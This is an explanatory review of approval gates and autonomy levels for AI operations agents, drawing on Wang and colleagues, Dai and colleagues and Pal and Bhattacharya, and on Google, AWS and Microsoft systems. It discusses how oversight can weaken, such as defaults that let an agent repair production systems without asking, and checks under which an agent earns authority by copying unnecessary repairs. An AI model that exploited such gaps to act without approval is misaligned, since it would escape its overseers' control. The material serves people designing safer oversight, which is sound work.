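An agent that lacks information can look for it before asking a person, and can do other work in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how several agents should make these choices when they share one person. In their example, a manager has several agents that each handle a purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept, though earlier orders may contain the figure.

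In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing figure, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. While the question is open, the agent can keep searching, and if it finds the figure it withdraws the question. The manager is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. Each period of delay, each search, each question sent and each answer given carries a penalty.

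The best policy for an agent with no other work sets two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after asking. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. In Wang and colleagues' example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance, and after five it has a 2.2% chance.

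A search costs 0.1, while an answer from the manager and a period of delay each cost 1. The manager is available half the time. Once the agent has asked, a successful search saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of two periods, or 3 in total. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures. The number of searches to make before asking depends on the cost of sending a question:

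| Cost of sending a question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If sending a question carries a penalty of 60, the agent should search more times before asking than it would after, because a search that succeeds before it asks avoids the penalty. A message to an engineer who is already at work may cause little disruption, so an operations agent should send it at once and keep investigating. If the message would wake someone, the agent should usually investigate first.

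Other useful work might seem to be a reason to put off asking, since the agent has something to do while it looks for the answer. Wang and colleagues show that it can have the opposite effect. In their example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer and one search settles whether they do. Sending a question, answering it and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. The expected costs work out as follows:

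| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with other work can do it while the manager answers, but a search would delay that work. Asking first is therefore slightly better, even though the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. This is true only because the agent can still search after asking and withdraw the question. If it couldn't, it should search first. Judging agents by how seldom they ask questions could therefore make their work slower and more costly.

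### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, a common approach is to give each one a priority score and answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks, a manager who is always available, and agents with no other work. Searching, asking and answering all take very little effort.

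- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
- Task B costs 1 for each period, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 for each period, and only the manager knows the answer.

The next table shows the expected total cost for each choice of which question to answer first.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
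|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A first, because it is more urgent. B's agent searches in the meantime and probably fails, but little is lost if B waits until the next period. Adding C, the least urgent task, reverses this order. The manager should now answer B while A's agent searches, because answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. A's search will probably succeed, and the manager can then go straight to C.

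The order also mattered in San Francisco, for a different reason. Stanford CIS pointed out that some driverless taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote workers treat each car as a separate case. Wang and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of dependence, because its tasks delay each other only by competing for the person's time. Operations teams often face both kinds of delay, because one service may be unable to recover until another has.

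Calculating the best plan for many tasks takes too long, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a pairwise policy, which calculates the lowest possible loss for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share one person. Subtracting the two separate losses from the pair's loss gives the loss caused by sharing. For example, suppose two tasks are both stuck until the manager answers, the manager is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2.

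For a larger group, the policy estimates future costs by adding all the single-task costs and pair prices. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future costs. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy costs at most twice the optimum if no search can succeed any more. They compared it with the optimum and other policies on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks.

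| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Plans each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always asks, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always asks, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% over the three simple rules come mostly from planning each task well. Taking the other tasks into account added only about 1% on average for groups this small, but it saved more in larger groups, including 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

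In a further test, agents running on gpt-6.1-sol each chose a supplier, and a script played the manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than planning each task separately. The test covered only ten groups of tasks and the saving varied widely between them, but the average was close to the predicted 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost the same.

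Wang and colleagues assume that the manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct, and that an agent never proceeds on a guess. In the test with gpt-6.1-sol, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer, but the researchers had designed the documents to make this possible. An operations agent may find a runbook and have no way to tell that it is out of date.

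The policy also requires estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When the researchers gave it wrong estimates, its average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in the worst single case it was 10.3% above. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the policy did worse than planning each task separately.

The assumption that a person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next is the one that fits on-call work least well. An engineer who is asleep at 3 a.m. will probably still be asleep at 3:05, and one who has just got up to answer a page will likely be available for a while. Once an alert has woken the engineer, further questions are much less disruptive. The system should therefore have its other open questions ready when the engineer logs in, including some that would not have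 justified a page by themselves.

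## A gate that weighs risk and on-call load

An approval gate determines whether a proposed action may run at once or must first go to a person. Besides the chance that a repair is right, the outcome can also depend on how much damage the repair could do and how busy the engineer is. Dai and colleagues built a gate that uses both risk and workload, for a system that can repair, escalate, wait or deliberately do nothing. In their view, most research on automated repair tries to produce better repairs, but deciding whether to intervene at all is the harder problem.

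### A limit on false remediation

The false remediation rate is the share of decisions in which the system carried out a repair that failed or made matters worse. The owner sets a limit on this rate, and the system looks for the policy that resolves the most incidents within that limit. Dai and colleagues model this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each decision earns a reward and may also add to a separate penalty total. The policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected penalty below the limit.

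The reward is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial fix or an escalation, and −κ for a failure. The cost is 1 for a false remediation and 0 for anything else. Escalating, waiting and doing nothing never count as false remediation, so a system that never attempted a repair would always stay within the limit, and only the reward favors attempting one.

To enforce the limit, training puts an extra price, λ, on each failed repair. It raises λ while the failure rate is above the limit and lowers λ when the rate is below. For a single repair that either works, with probability p, or fails, the expected value is p − (κ + λ)(1 − p). Escalation is worth 0, so the system should escalate when

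**p < (κ + λ) / (1 + κ + λ)**

If κ is 1 and λ is 4, the threshold is 0.833, the same as the payment service's. Setting a limit is therefore another way to set the penalty for a mistake, as Franc and colleagues proved for simpler classifiers.

The payment service's threshold falls when the engineer is busy, but Dai and colleagues' reward ignores workload: an escalation earns 0 whether the engineer is idle or overwhelmed. The reward also includes no explicit penalty for a long outage, only a discount on later rewards.

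*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a constrained decision process has to meet its limit only on average, not in each case. Over 100 alerts, a system could meet a 10% limit on failures while failing on 5% of the 90 routine alerts and 55% of the 10 from the payment service. The limit also counts a failed attempt to clear a cache the same as a restart that corrupts a database. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns against confusing this kind of training with a hard safety filter. Dai and colleagues add a filter that checks each repair before it runs.

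### Three separate risk checks

Restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart can do far more harm. The filter therefore rates each repair on three risks.

Blast radius is how much of the wider system an action can affect. Using a map of which services depend on which, the system predicts the chance that each service's speed, errors or load will change noticeably within 60 seconds of the repair, then averages these chances. In Dai and colleagues' example, the database restart scores 0.70 and the cache clearance 0.10. The average gives a payment service no more weight than a minor one, and it depends on a complete map. *TORAI* (2026) reports that only 27 of 64 services had tracing in another deployment of the application Dai and colleagues used for their tests, so a map built from those traces would have missed the other 37.

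Reversibility is the chance that an action can be undone successfully and in time. A model learns it from records of past rollbacks. The database restart scores 0.25 and the cache clearance 0.98. The filter uses irreversibility, which is one minus reversibility, or 0.75 for the restart and 0.02 for the cache clearance.

The third risk is disagreement between models. Five models, each trained on a different random sample of the records, predict the chances that a repair will work, partly work or fail. The further their predictions are from the average prediction, the higher the risk. Disagreement suggests that the records contain few similar cases. It doesn't measure the chance of failure, because five models that all predict a 50% chance of success agree perfectly. They can also agree and be wrong, since they all learn from the same records.

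The filter compares each risk with its own limit and rejects the repair if any one is too high. If it combined them into a single score, a low risk could offset a high one. GuardedAct, the system that Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, has this problem. It scores each repair as

1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

and runs the repair without approval if the score is at least 0.6. B is the repair's blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is reversibility, which is 0.10 for a restart. If the restart has the largest blast radius, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. But if the language model also proposes a repair with 2.5 times the blast radius, the restart's score rises to 0.64 and it runs automatically. Adding a more dangerous option has made the restart look safe.

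Separate limits avoid this but have to be set well. Dai and colleagues' system varies its limits with the situation, much as Google's risk check rates the same action differently during a regional traffic peak. Dai and colleagues don't explain how their system sets the limits.

The scores are also uncertain. Draining connections means sending a program no new requests while it finishes the ones it has. Cai and colleagues give draining a reversibility of 0.20, based on 30 recoveries they labelled by hand, but an example in Dai and colleagues' paper implies 0.88. With a limit of 0.55 on irreversibility, a drain would fail the check with the first score and pass with the second.

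### Learning from past incidents

To estimate how likely a repair is to work, the system finds the eight past incidents most similar to the current one, preferring those with the same type of fault. A model uses each incident to predict the repair's chance of success, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to closer matches. An incident with a similarity of 0.95 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.85. This average makes up 60% of the repair's final score. The other 40% is a separate estimate of the repair's long-run value, including what may happen afterward.

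Like Shani and Meek's controller, the system learns only from records, so a rare repair may look better than it is. If a team has tried a repair twice and it worked both times, a simple estimate puts its success rate at 100%. The training method, conservative Q-learning, counters this by lowering the estimated value of actions that the new policy favours but the logs seldom contain.

As printed, the training procedure checks the false remediation rate against the limit using the repairs in the logs. Those repairs are the old operator's choices, so the measured rate stays the same however the new policy changes. To measure the new policy's rate, the procedure would have to give more weight to records that match the new policy's choices. Dai and colleagues mention such a weighting elsewhere, and their results do change with the limit, so their code may include it. The multiplier λ can also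 be hard to tune, which *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives as the reason a similar method that learns from records is unstable.

### The gate formula

After the filter has removed the risky repairs, the system takes the one with the highest score. The gate then estimates the benefit of escalating instead:

**benefit of escalating = σ(w₁ × load + w₂ × criticality + w₃ × severity + w₄ × confidence + w₅ × centrality + b)**

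Load is how busy the on-call staff are, criticality is how important the service is to the business, confidence is how likely the system rates its diagnosis to be correct, and centrality is how central the service is in the dependency map. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system learns the weights w₁ to w₅ and the constant b from the records. Higher criticality raises the result, and higher confidence or load lowers it.

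Dai and colleagues don't publish the weights, but suppose the weight on load is −2 and the gate's value is 0.38 at a load of 0.45. If the load rises to 0.85 and nothing else changes, the value falls to 0.22, and a repair with a score of 0.3 would now run instead of going to a person.

The repair runs if its score is higher than the gate's value. If no repair passes the filter, the gate chooses between escalating and waiting. It's unclear when the system would ever choose to do nothing, because the published steps compare a repair only with escalation.

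### A restart rejected and a drain allowed

Dai and colleagues illustrate the process with a network fault that cuts off part of a payment service. The diagnosis has a confidence of 0.72, the on-call load is 0.45 and the service is highly critical. The runbook that best matches the fault (0.80) would restart the service, but this could corrupt payments in progress and disrupt six other services.

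| | Blast radius | Irreversibility | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.38 | Rejected |
| Drain connections | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 | Allowed |

The limit on irreversibility here is 0.55, so the filter rejects the restart. Draining connections passes all three checks, and its score is above the gate's value of 0.38. The system drains the connections, and the incident is over in 52 seconds. With a fixed gate, the system would have escalated the case.

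The restart missed the limit by only 0.04, so a slightly looser limit would have allowed it. The blast radius of 0.52 is puzzling because, by the formula, it means the restart should disturb about 21 of the application's 41 services, not six. The repairs in the experiment came with preset values for blast radius and reversibility, and the figures may partly reflect those values.

### The test on a ticket-booking application

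The experiment used Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services. Dai and colleagues injected 11 types of fault, such as lost network packets and exhausted memory, into one service at a time. The fault types follow *RCAEval* (2024), a benchmark for diagnosing such faults. The system had 12 possible repairs, with four to six suited to each fault type. Each repair ran in a fresh copy of the application. It counted as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, so a restart that hid a memory leak for a few minutes would count.

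The tests produced 8,320 decision records from 1,664 faults. Dai and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. They don't say whether they kept all records of one fault in the same group. If they didn't, some test cases would closely resemble training cases.

The decisions in the logs came from a program that simulated an operator, and no real engineers took part. The program usually chose a suitable repair but picked one at random a quarter of the time. It escalated more often when the load was high and the diagnosis was uncertain.

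Zhao and colleagues rank tests with injected faults just above untested designs as evidence, because such tests compare methods without showing how any of them handles real failures. The runbook's results show how much the test conditions matter. It resolved 76.1% of incidents in this test, but in the test by Tian and colleagues, where faults overlapped and the application kept running, only four of a runbook's 179 repairs reached a fault that ended up repaired.

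### Fewer failures or fewer attempts

Dai and colleagues' system had a false remediation rate of 0.112, 39% lower than the runbook's 0.183, and a success rate of 78.6%, compared with the runbook's 76.1%. But it escalated 36.5% of cases, while the runbook escalated none. A system can reduce its failed repairs by attempting fewer, and Zhao and colleagues warn that handing unresolved work to operators can make success rates look better.

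Whether that happened here depends on the rate's denominator, which Dai and colleagues don't state. Their cost applies to every decision, so the denominator probably includes escalated cases. On that assumption, the last column below shows each rate divided by the share of cases that the system didn't escalate.

| Method | Success | False remediation | Escalated | Failures among cases not escalated |
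|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 0.183 | 0% | 18.3% |
| Language model, no risk check | 72.4% | 0.214 | 0% | 21.4% |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 77.8% | 0.138 | 49.5% | 27.3% |
| Limit on one overall cost | 77.1% | 0.142 | 22.1% | 18.2% |
| New system, risks combined in one score | 76.9% | 0.152 | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| New system, no risk filter | 73.1% | 0.201 | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| New system, fixed gate | 77.9% | 0.124 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
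| New system, complete | 78.6% | 0.112 | 36.5% | 17.6% |

On this reading, the complete system's repairs were hardly safer than the runbook's. A runbook that passed a random 36.5% of cases to people would have a false remediation rate of 0.116, almost the same as the complete system's 0.112. The complete system may also have waited or done nothing in some of the cases it didn't escalate, but Dai and colleagues don't report how many. If it did so in more than 2.3% of all decisions, its repairs failed more often than the runbook's.

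If the rate is instead a share of the repairs the system carried out, the drop from 0.183 to 0.112 means the repairs themselves improved. A count of the repairs would settle which meaning is correct.

A comparison at equal escalation avoids part of this problem. Dai and colleagues adjusted five methods so that each escalated about 34% of cases. The complete system had a false remediation rate of 0.114, against 0.141 with a fixed gate and between 0.138 and 0.148 for three other learned methods. This is the best evidence that the system chooses well which cases to escalate. The final test had about 1,250 records, so the complete system made about 34 fewer failed repairs than the fixed gate. However, if escalated cases are in the denominator, a runbook that escalated 34.5% of cases at random would score 0.120, which is better than all four alternatives, so beating them may not be difficult.

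Dai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The false remediation rate rose to 0.158 without the estimate from similar incidents and to 0.141 without the conservative part of the training. The evidence for checking the three risks separately is weaker. Combining them raised the rate to 0.152, but the combined version also escalated less than half as often as the full system, and its failure rate among the cases it did not escalate was nearly the same. Dai and colleagues did not include the combined version in their comparison at equal escalation rates.

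The system coped well with wrong diagnoses. When Dai and colleagues replaced the diagnosed cause with a random one in 10% of incidents, the false remediation rate rose only to 0.128, compared with 0.206 for the runbook.

### Missing the limit

The owner's limit in these tests was 0.10, so the system did not meet it. Dai and colleagues call the limit a hard requirement, but they also say their argument for meeting it is not a formal guarantee. That argument holds only if the logs cover every situation the system will face, which nobody can check.

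With a limit of 0.05, the rate was 0.078 and the system escalated 48.2% of cases. With a limit of 0.20, the rate was 0.162 and the system escalated 18.4%. Lowering the limit therefore makes the system more cautious, but an owner who needs a rate below 0.10 would have to find the right limit by testing. If the rate's denominator includes escalated cases, the stricter limit also reduced failures among the cases that the system kept, from 19.9% at 0.20 to 15.1% at 0.05.

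The recovery times are implausibly short for real on-call work. The average was 126, apparently in seconds, compared with 138 for the runbook. Google allows an engineer five minutes just to respond to an urgent page. If each escalated case took five minutes, the rest would have to average 26 seconds for the overall average to be 126. The simulated engineers must have taken much less than five minutes. Dai and colleagues count incidents that people resolved after an escalation as successes, but don't explain how the simulation decided whether a person succeeded or how long it took.

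### Escalating less under load

The system escalated 36.5% of cases with the new gate and 43.8% with a fixed gate. The gap remained when the on-call staff were busy.

| On-call load | New gate | Fixed gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 7.2% |

Dai and colleagues write that the fixed gate "barely scales down" as load grows, but its escalation rate fell by about four-fifths, possibly because other parts of the system also take load into account. The new gate's rate fell by nine-tenths, so the gate itself accounts for only part of that reduction. Unlike the fixed gate, the new one also uses criticality, severity and diagnosis confidence. No test removed only load from these inputs, so load's contribution to the better results is unknown.

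Escalating less when people are busy is sensible, but escalating only 2.8% of cases may be too little. Dai and colleagues don't report failures at different loads. If 17.6% of the cases the system keeps end in a failed repair at every load, the false remediation rate at a load of 0.8 would be about 0.17, well above the limit of 0.10. It could be even higher, because the extra cases the system keeps are ones it would normally escalate.

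The system may instead have waited in many of these cases, since it can wait when no repair passes the filter. That would keep the number of failed repairs low while outages continued. A team that uses such a gate should track failed repairs and waiting time during busy periods separately from other hours, because an average over all hours would hide both problems.

The simulation also leaves out the effect of escalations on load. Each record has a fixed load, so sending a case to a person doesn't make the next case wait longer. Saketos and colleagues' rule calculates that delay and counts it against escalating, but this gate does not.

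### Labels that leave out the engineer

The gate learns from cases in which the simulated operator carried out a repair. If the repair failed, the case is labeled as one the operator should have escalated, and if it worked, as one the operator was right to handle. The gate therefore learns to predict failed repairs, whereas Madras and colleagues' models learn where a person would do better. The gate would treat two repairs the same if each had a 40% chance of failing, even if an engineer would fail 5% of the time on one incident and 40% on the other.

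The labels also contain no reason to escalate less when people are busy, because the engineers' workload can't change whether a repair works in an isolated copy of the application. The effect may come from the simulated operator, which escalated more of the doubtful cases when load was high. The repairs left in the records from busy periods therefore had clearer diagnoses and probably failed less often. The gate could have learned from this that repairs are safer when engineers are busy. The gate also takes diagnosis confidence as an input, which should reduce this error but may not remove it.

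*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of escalation as the difference between the person's accuracy and the system's on the escalated cases, when the records contain both answers. Teams rarely have the system's result for a repair that was escalated.

If a team has only the engineer's result or the system's result for each case, it can compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it, which should be similar except for who handled them. If engineers resolve 85% of the incidents that the gate only just escalates and the system resolves 75% of those it only just keeps, escalation raises the resolution rate by about 10 percentage points at the cut-off. This estimate may not hold for cases far from the cut-off, and a team with a few alerts a week would need years to collect enough cases near it. Where a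 realistic copy of the service exists, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, it is better to run the system's proposed repair there after each escalation and record whether it works.

### A gate based on familiarity and value

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a simpler gate for business processes, which a company can work out from its records before it has any AI agent. It sends a step to a person if any of these is true:

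- The records contain fewer than a set number of similar situations.
- The next step is too hard to predict from what people did before.
- The value at stake is too high.

They measure predictability by entropy, in bits. Entropy is 0 if people always took the same next step, 1 if they took two steps equally often, and 2 if they took four equally often. They score value on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. If the most valuable kind of situation involved a million euros on average, a limit of 0.6 would send anything above about 4,000 euros to a person.

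Pal and Bhattacharya tested the gate on a multinational company's purchasing records, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. They required at least 50 similar situations and set the limits at 2 bits and a value of 0.6. The gate left 72.2% of steps to the software, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, those shares fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. A typical case has five or six events, and one doubtful step is enough to bring a person in, so a low escalation rate per decision can still mean people get involved in most incidents.

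Pal and Bhattacharya trained a simple agent on the older 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. It always took the most common next step. At 2 bits, it matched what people had done in 63.7% of the steps it handled, and it completed 16.1% of cases with no help and no mismatch. They also report that 49.6% of cases ended safely, but this figure counts every escalated step as correct. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a purchase can have more than one acceptable next step.

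| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Cases that ended safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Lowering the limit from 2 bits to 1.5 requires 0.76 more human decisions per case and makes six more cases in 100 end safely. The stricter limit is worthwhile if preventing one bad outcome is worth more than about 13 human decisions. This calculation assumes, as Pal and Bhattacharya do, that each human decision adds the same burden however many others are waiting, so their gate would keep sending people the same share of steps during a surge.

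The gate also rates the situation rather than the action. At Dai and colleagues' payment service, it could have escalated the incident or let the software proceed, but it could not have rejected the restart and allowed the drain. An operations team needs to distinguish between actions because two repairs for the same fault can carry very different risks.

Pal and Bhattacharya's method is more useful for checking whether a team has enough records to rely on a learned gate. When they described each situation only by the current activity, 3.2% of decisions were of a type with fewer than 1,000 examples. When they added details such as the value and whether a person or a program was acting, the share rose to 12.5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) reports similar gaps in data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions.

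Dai and colleagues' system has far fewer records to learn from. Its roughly 5,800 training records cover 11 types of fault with about five suitable repairs each, or about 100 records per combination. Dividing each combination into three levels of on-call load would leave about 35 records, before taking criticality or severity into account. Five models trained on so few examples could easily agree by chance, so a team should also require a minimum number of similar records before the system may act alone.

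## Approval levels in production systems

Companies have to decide what an operations agent may do long before they have enough records to train a gate. They commonly require a person to approve every change at first, then drop that requirement for particular kinds of repair once the agent has proved reliable at them. Companies describe these stages as autonomy levels, each of which defines the steps a system may take without a person's approval.

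### Google's five levels

Google Cloud defines its levels by who does each of five jobs.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Directs a series of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
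| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L2, the payment service's agent would prepare the restart and run it once an engineer approved it. At L3, it would run the restart by itself and often notify an engineer. At L4, it could also try a second repair if the first failed, undo a repair that made things worse, and keep working on the incident until the service was stable.

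One agent can work at different levels for different cases. AI Operator, Google's agent that responds first to alerts, works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. This is a coarse version of the cost rule, because Google applies L2 where a mistake would do the most damage. At L2 the agent needs approval however confident it is, which amounts to an escalation threshold of 100%.

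### How an agent earns authority

L1 often requires only that the diagnostic tools exist and engineers use them. L2 requires confidence that the agent proposes correct repairs, and a safe way to carry them out. The step to L3 is the hardest because nobody checks the repair before it runs. The agent must show a sustained, statistically significant success rate against records that people have verified, and it gains L3 only for specific, well-defined situations. L4 requires it to handle incidents that need several steps. Google hasn't published the success rate or number of cases an agent needs at any level.

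Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and a fixed check compares the proposed repair with the recorded one. An answer of "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version.

The records come in three grades: bronze, silver and gold. Experts verify the gold labels. Software produces the bronze and silver labels, and Google calibrates the confidence of the silver ones against the gold. Errors in the labels would distort an agent's measured success rate, so engineers also review a varied sample of incidents by hand. To collect more gold labels with little effort, Google's incident software suggests which repair worked as soon as an engineer declares an incident mitigated, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion.

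The repair check measures agreement with engineers, so an agent gets no credit for a rollback that would have worked if the engineer changed the configuration instead. More worryingly, if an engineer restarted a service that was about to recover by itself, the check counts the restart as correct, and an agent can earn authority by copying unnecessary repairs. Google Cloud doesn't say whether its gold records include cases where the right answer was to do nothing.

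### Checks on each action

Even at L3, AI Operator can't change a live service directly. It sends a request to a separate control program, which holds a list of permitted repairs and turns the request into a specific plan. The program then does a dry run, which predicts the result and how much of the system the repair could affect, without changing anything. It also checks that the repair relates to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.

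The risk assessment depends on current conditions, including releases in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and how much more downtime the service's target allows. Before moving traffic away from a group of machines, the program checks that the remaining machines can handle it. In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) note that a rollback is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. They also describe rules that forbid global restarts at peak times or require two people to approve.

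If the risk score is too high or the live system is in an unusual state, the control program turns an L3 request into an L2 request and sends it to an engineer. The agent loses its authority only for that action and doesn't need a new test to get it back.

This automatic drop could cause trouble in a large outage, when many services would be in an unusual state at once. Many repairs that normally run by themselves would then need approval just when engineers were busiest. Waymo's cars produced the same kind of surge of requests in San Francisco. Dai and colleagues' gate instead escalates less as load rises. Under the cost rule, whether to escalate more or less depends on which grows proportionally faster, the cost of a wrong action or the cost of a page. If the cost of a wrong restart at the payment service rises from 60 to 120 during the outage and the cost of a page rises from 10 to 20,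 the threshold stays at 0.833. Google Cloud describes no adjustment for the number of requests already waiting.

Google's engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 across all systems. Google also requires agent actions to be easy to interrupt.

At every level, each agent also has its own identity and gets access only when it needs it, so it never works with its developers' standing credentials, and rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that gets caught in a loop. Google Cloud also requires agents to explain which options they rejected, and its continuity plans must cover failures of the AI itself.

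### Before and after the repair

A different Google system, which can only read data, holds an alert for about two minutes before it reaches a person. It looks up recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the evidence. At the payment service, a two-minute hold adds 2 units of loss, so holding the alert is worthwhile if the findings save the engineer more than two minutes on average.

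After a repair, AI Operator waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If the alert is still active, the agent investigates again and looks for another repair; otherwise it stops. The wait has to be long enough to show whether a restart only hid a memory leak, but Google hasn't published its length.

When AI Operator can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it escalates immediately and posts its full investigation so the engineer can continue it. Better handovers justify escalating more often. For example, if the attached investigation cut the cost of a page at the payment service from 10 to 8, the escalation threshold would rise from 0.833 to 0.867.

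### What Google has measured

Google's published gains in repair time come from tools that help a person diagnose the fault. One tool suggests a likely cause and ways to verify it. In a controlled comparison, it cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. The other builds a dashboard for each incident from the most relevant evidence. Google Cloud reports that it reduces repair time by about 44% for the incidents it supports. This figure is harder to interpret, because Google Cloud doesn't say how it made the comparison, and the supported incidents may be easier than the rest.

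AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google hasn't published how its autonomous repairs affect repair time or how often they fail. The 10% and 44% figures are therefore evidence for L1, and they don't show that removing the approval step saves time or is safe. All of these figures come from Google, which built the systems.

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, also at Google, show that an approval can add little. In their simulated outage, an engineer reviews a proposed restart and approves it as sound, but the restart fails because a faulty configuration change caused the outage. They expect the approval step to change as confidence in the agents grows.

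### Amazon's agents

The team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gives its agent less authority than Google gives AI Operator. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when a model's answers were stalling partway through. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis with the evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read it and gave a one-sentence decision on what to do.

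The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. It only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. When a judgement is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agents working on the same incident share a record of what they have escalated, so ten agents file one ticket with the responsible team instead of ten.

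Kiro's engineers correct the agent when it is wrong, and each correction goes into every later session. Somarouthu, who works on Kiro, reports that the software for capturing these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending, which could have spread a mistake to every later investigation. Engineers and a nightly job now maintain the agent's library of written procedures. The account does not include a rate of wrong diagnoses.

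AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that its Ops Agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves. The agent checks that the action is safe before running it, then confirms that the problem is gone. It corresponds to Google's L2 and has no documented way to promote a repair to L3.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the AWS agent as a customer three days after AWS first let it make changes. The agent can't make changes until an administrator sets up the feature. Once a person approves an action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation. It refuses some actions even with approval, including deletions and changes to the limits on its own permissions.

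Takayama deliberately broke two demonstration systems to test the agent. In the first, a missing firewall rule had cut off a database. The agent planned to restore the rule but couldn't, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that operation. In the second, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. A fixed list prevents the agent from performing operations that AWS hasn't prepared for, but it also excludes some correct repairs, which an engineer then has to make.

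### Microsoft's defaults

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which a person approves each change, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and then reports. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and routine reports.

The defaults don't fully match this advice. A new agent starts in Review, but each incident response plan a team creates for it starts in Autonomous. The agent's own mode applies only when a plan has no mode set. A team that accepts every default could therefore have an agent that repairs production incidents without asking, even though its settings page shows Review.

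Permissions provide a second check. According to Microsoft, an agent in Autonomous mode that lacks permission for a change has to ask a person for temporary access. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails or post messages without approval unless the team adds separate rules.

Withdrawing authority also takes more work than at Google. Because each plan keeps its own mode, switching the whole agent to Review would not change plans already set to Autonomous. An administrator would have to edit each of those plans or remove the agent's permissions.

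Microsoft advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve, but that is too short for many services. A team needs 17 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a restart works more than 83.3% of the time, the payment service's threshold, or 27 attempts in all if one fails. A service with three such alerts a week would allow at most 12 attempts in four weeks. If a mistake is fifty times as bad as an escalation, the team would need 149 successes in a row. The team should also count repairs that still hold some time later instead of approvals, because an engineer can approve a repair that then fails.

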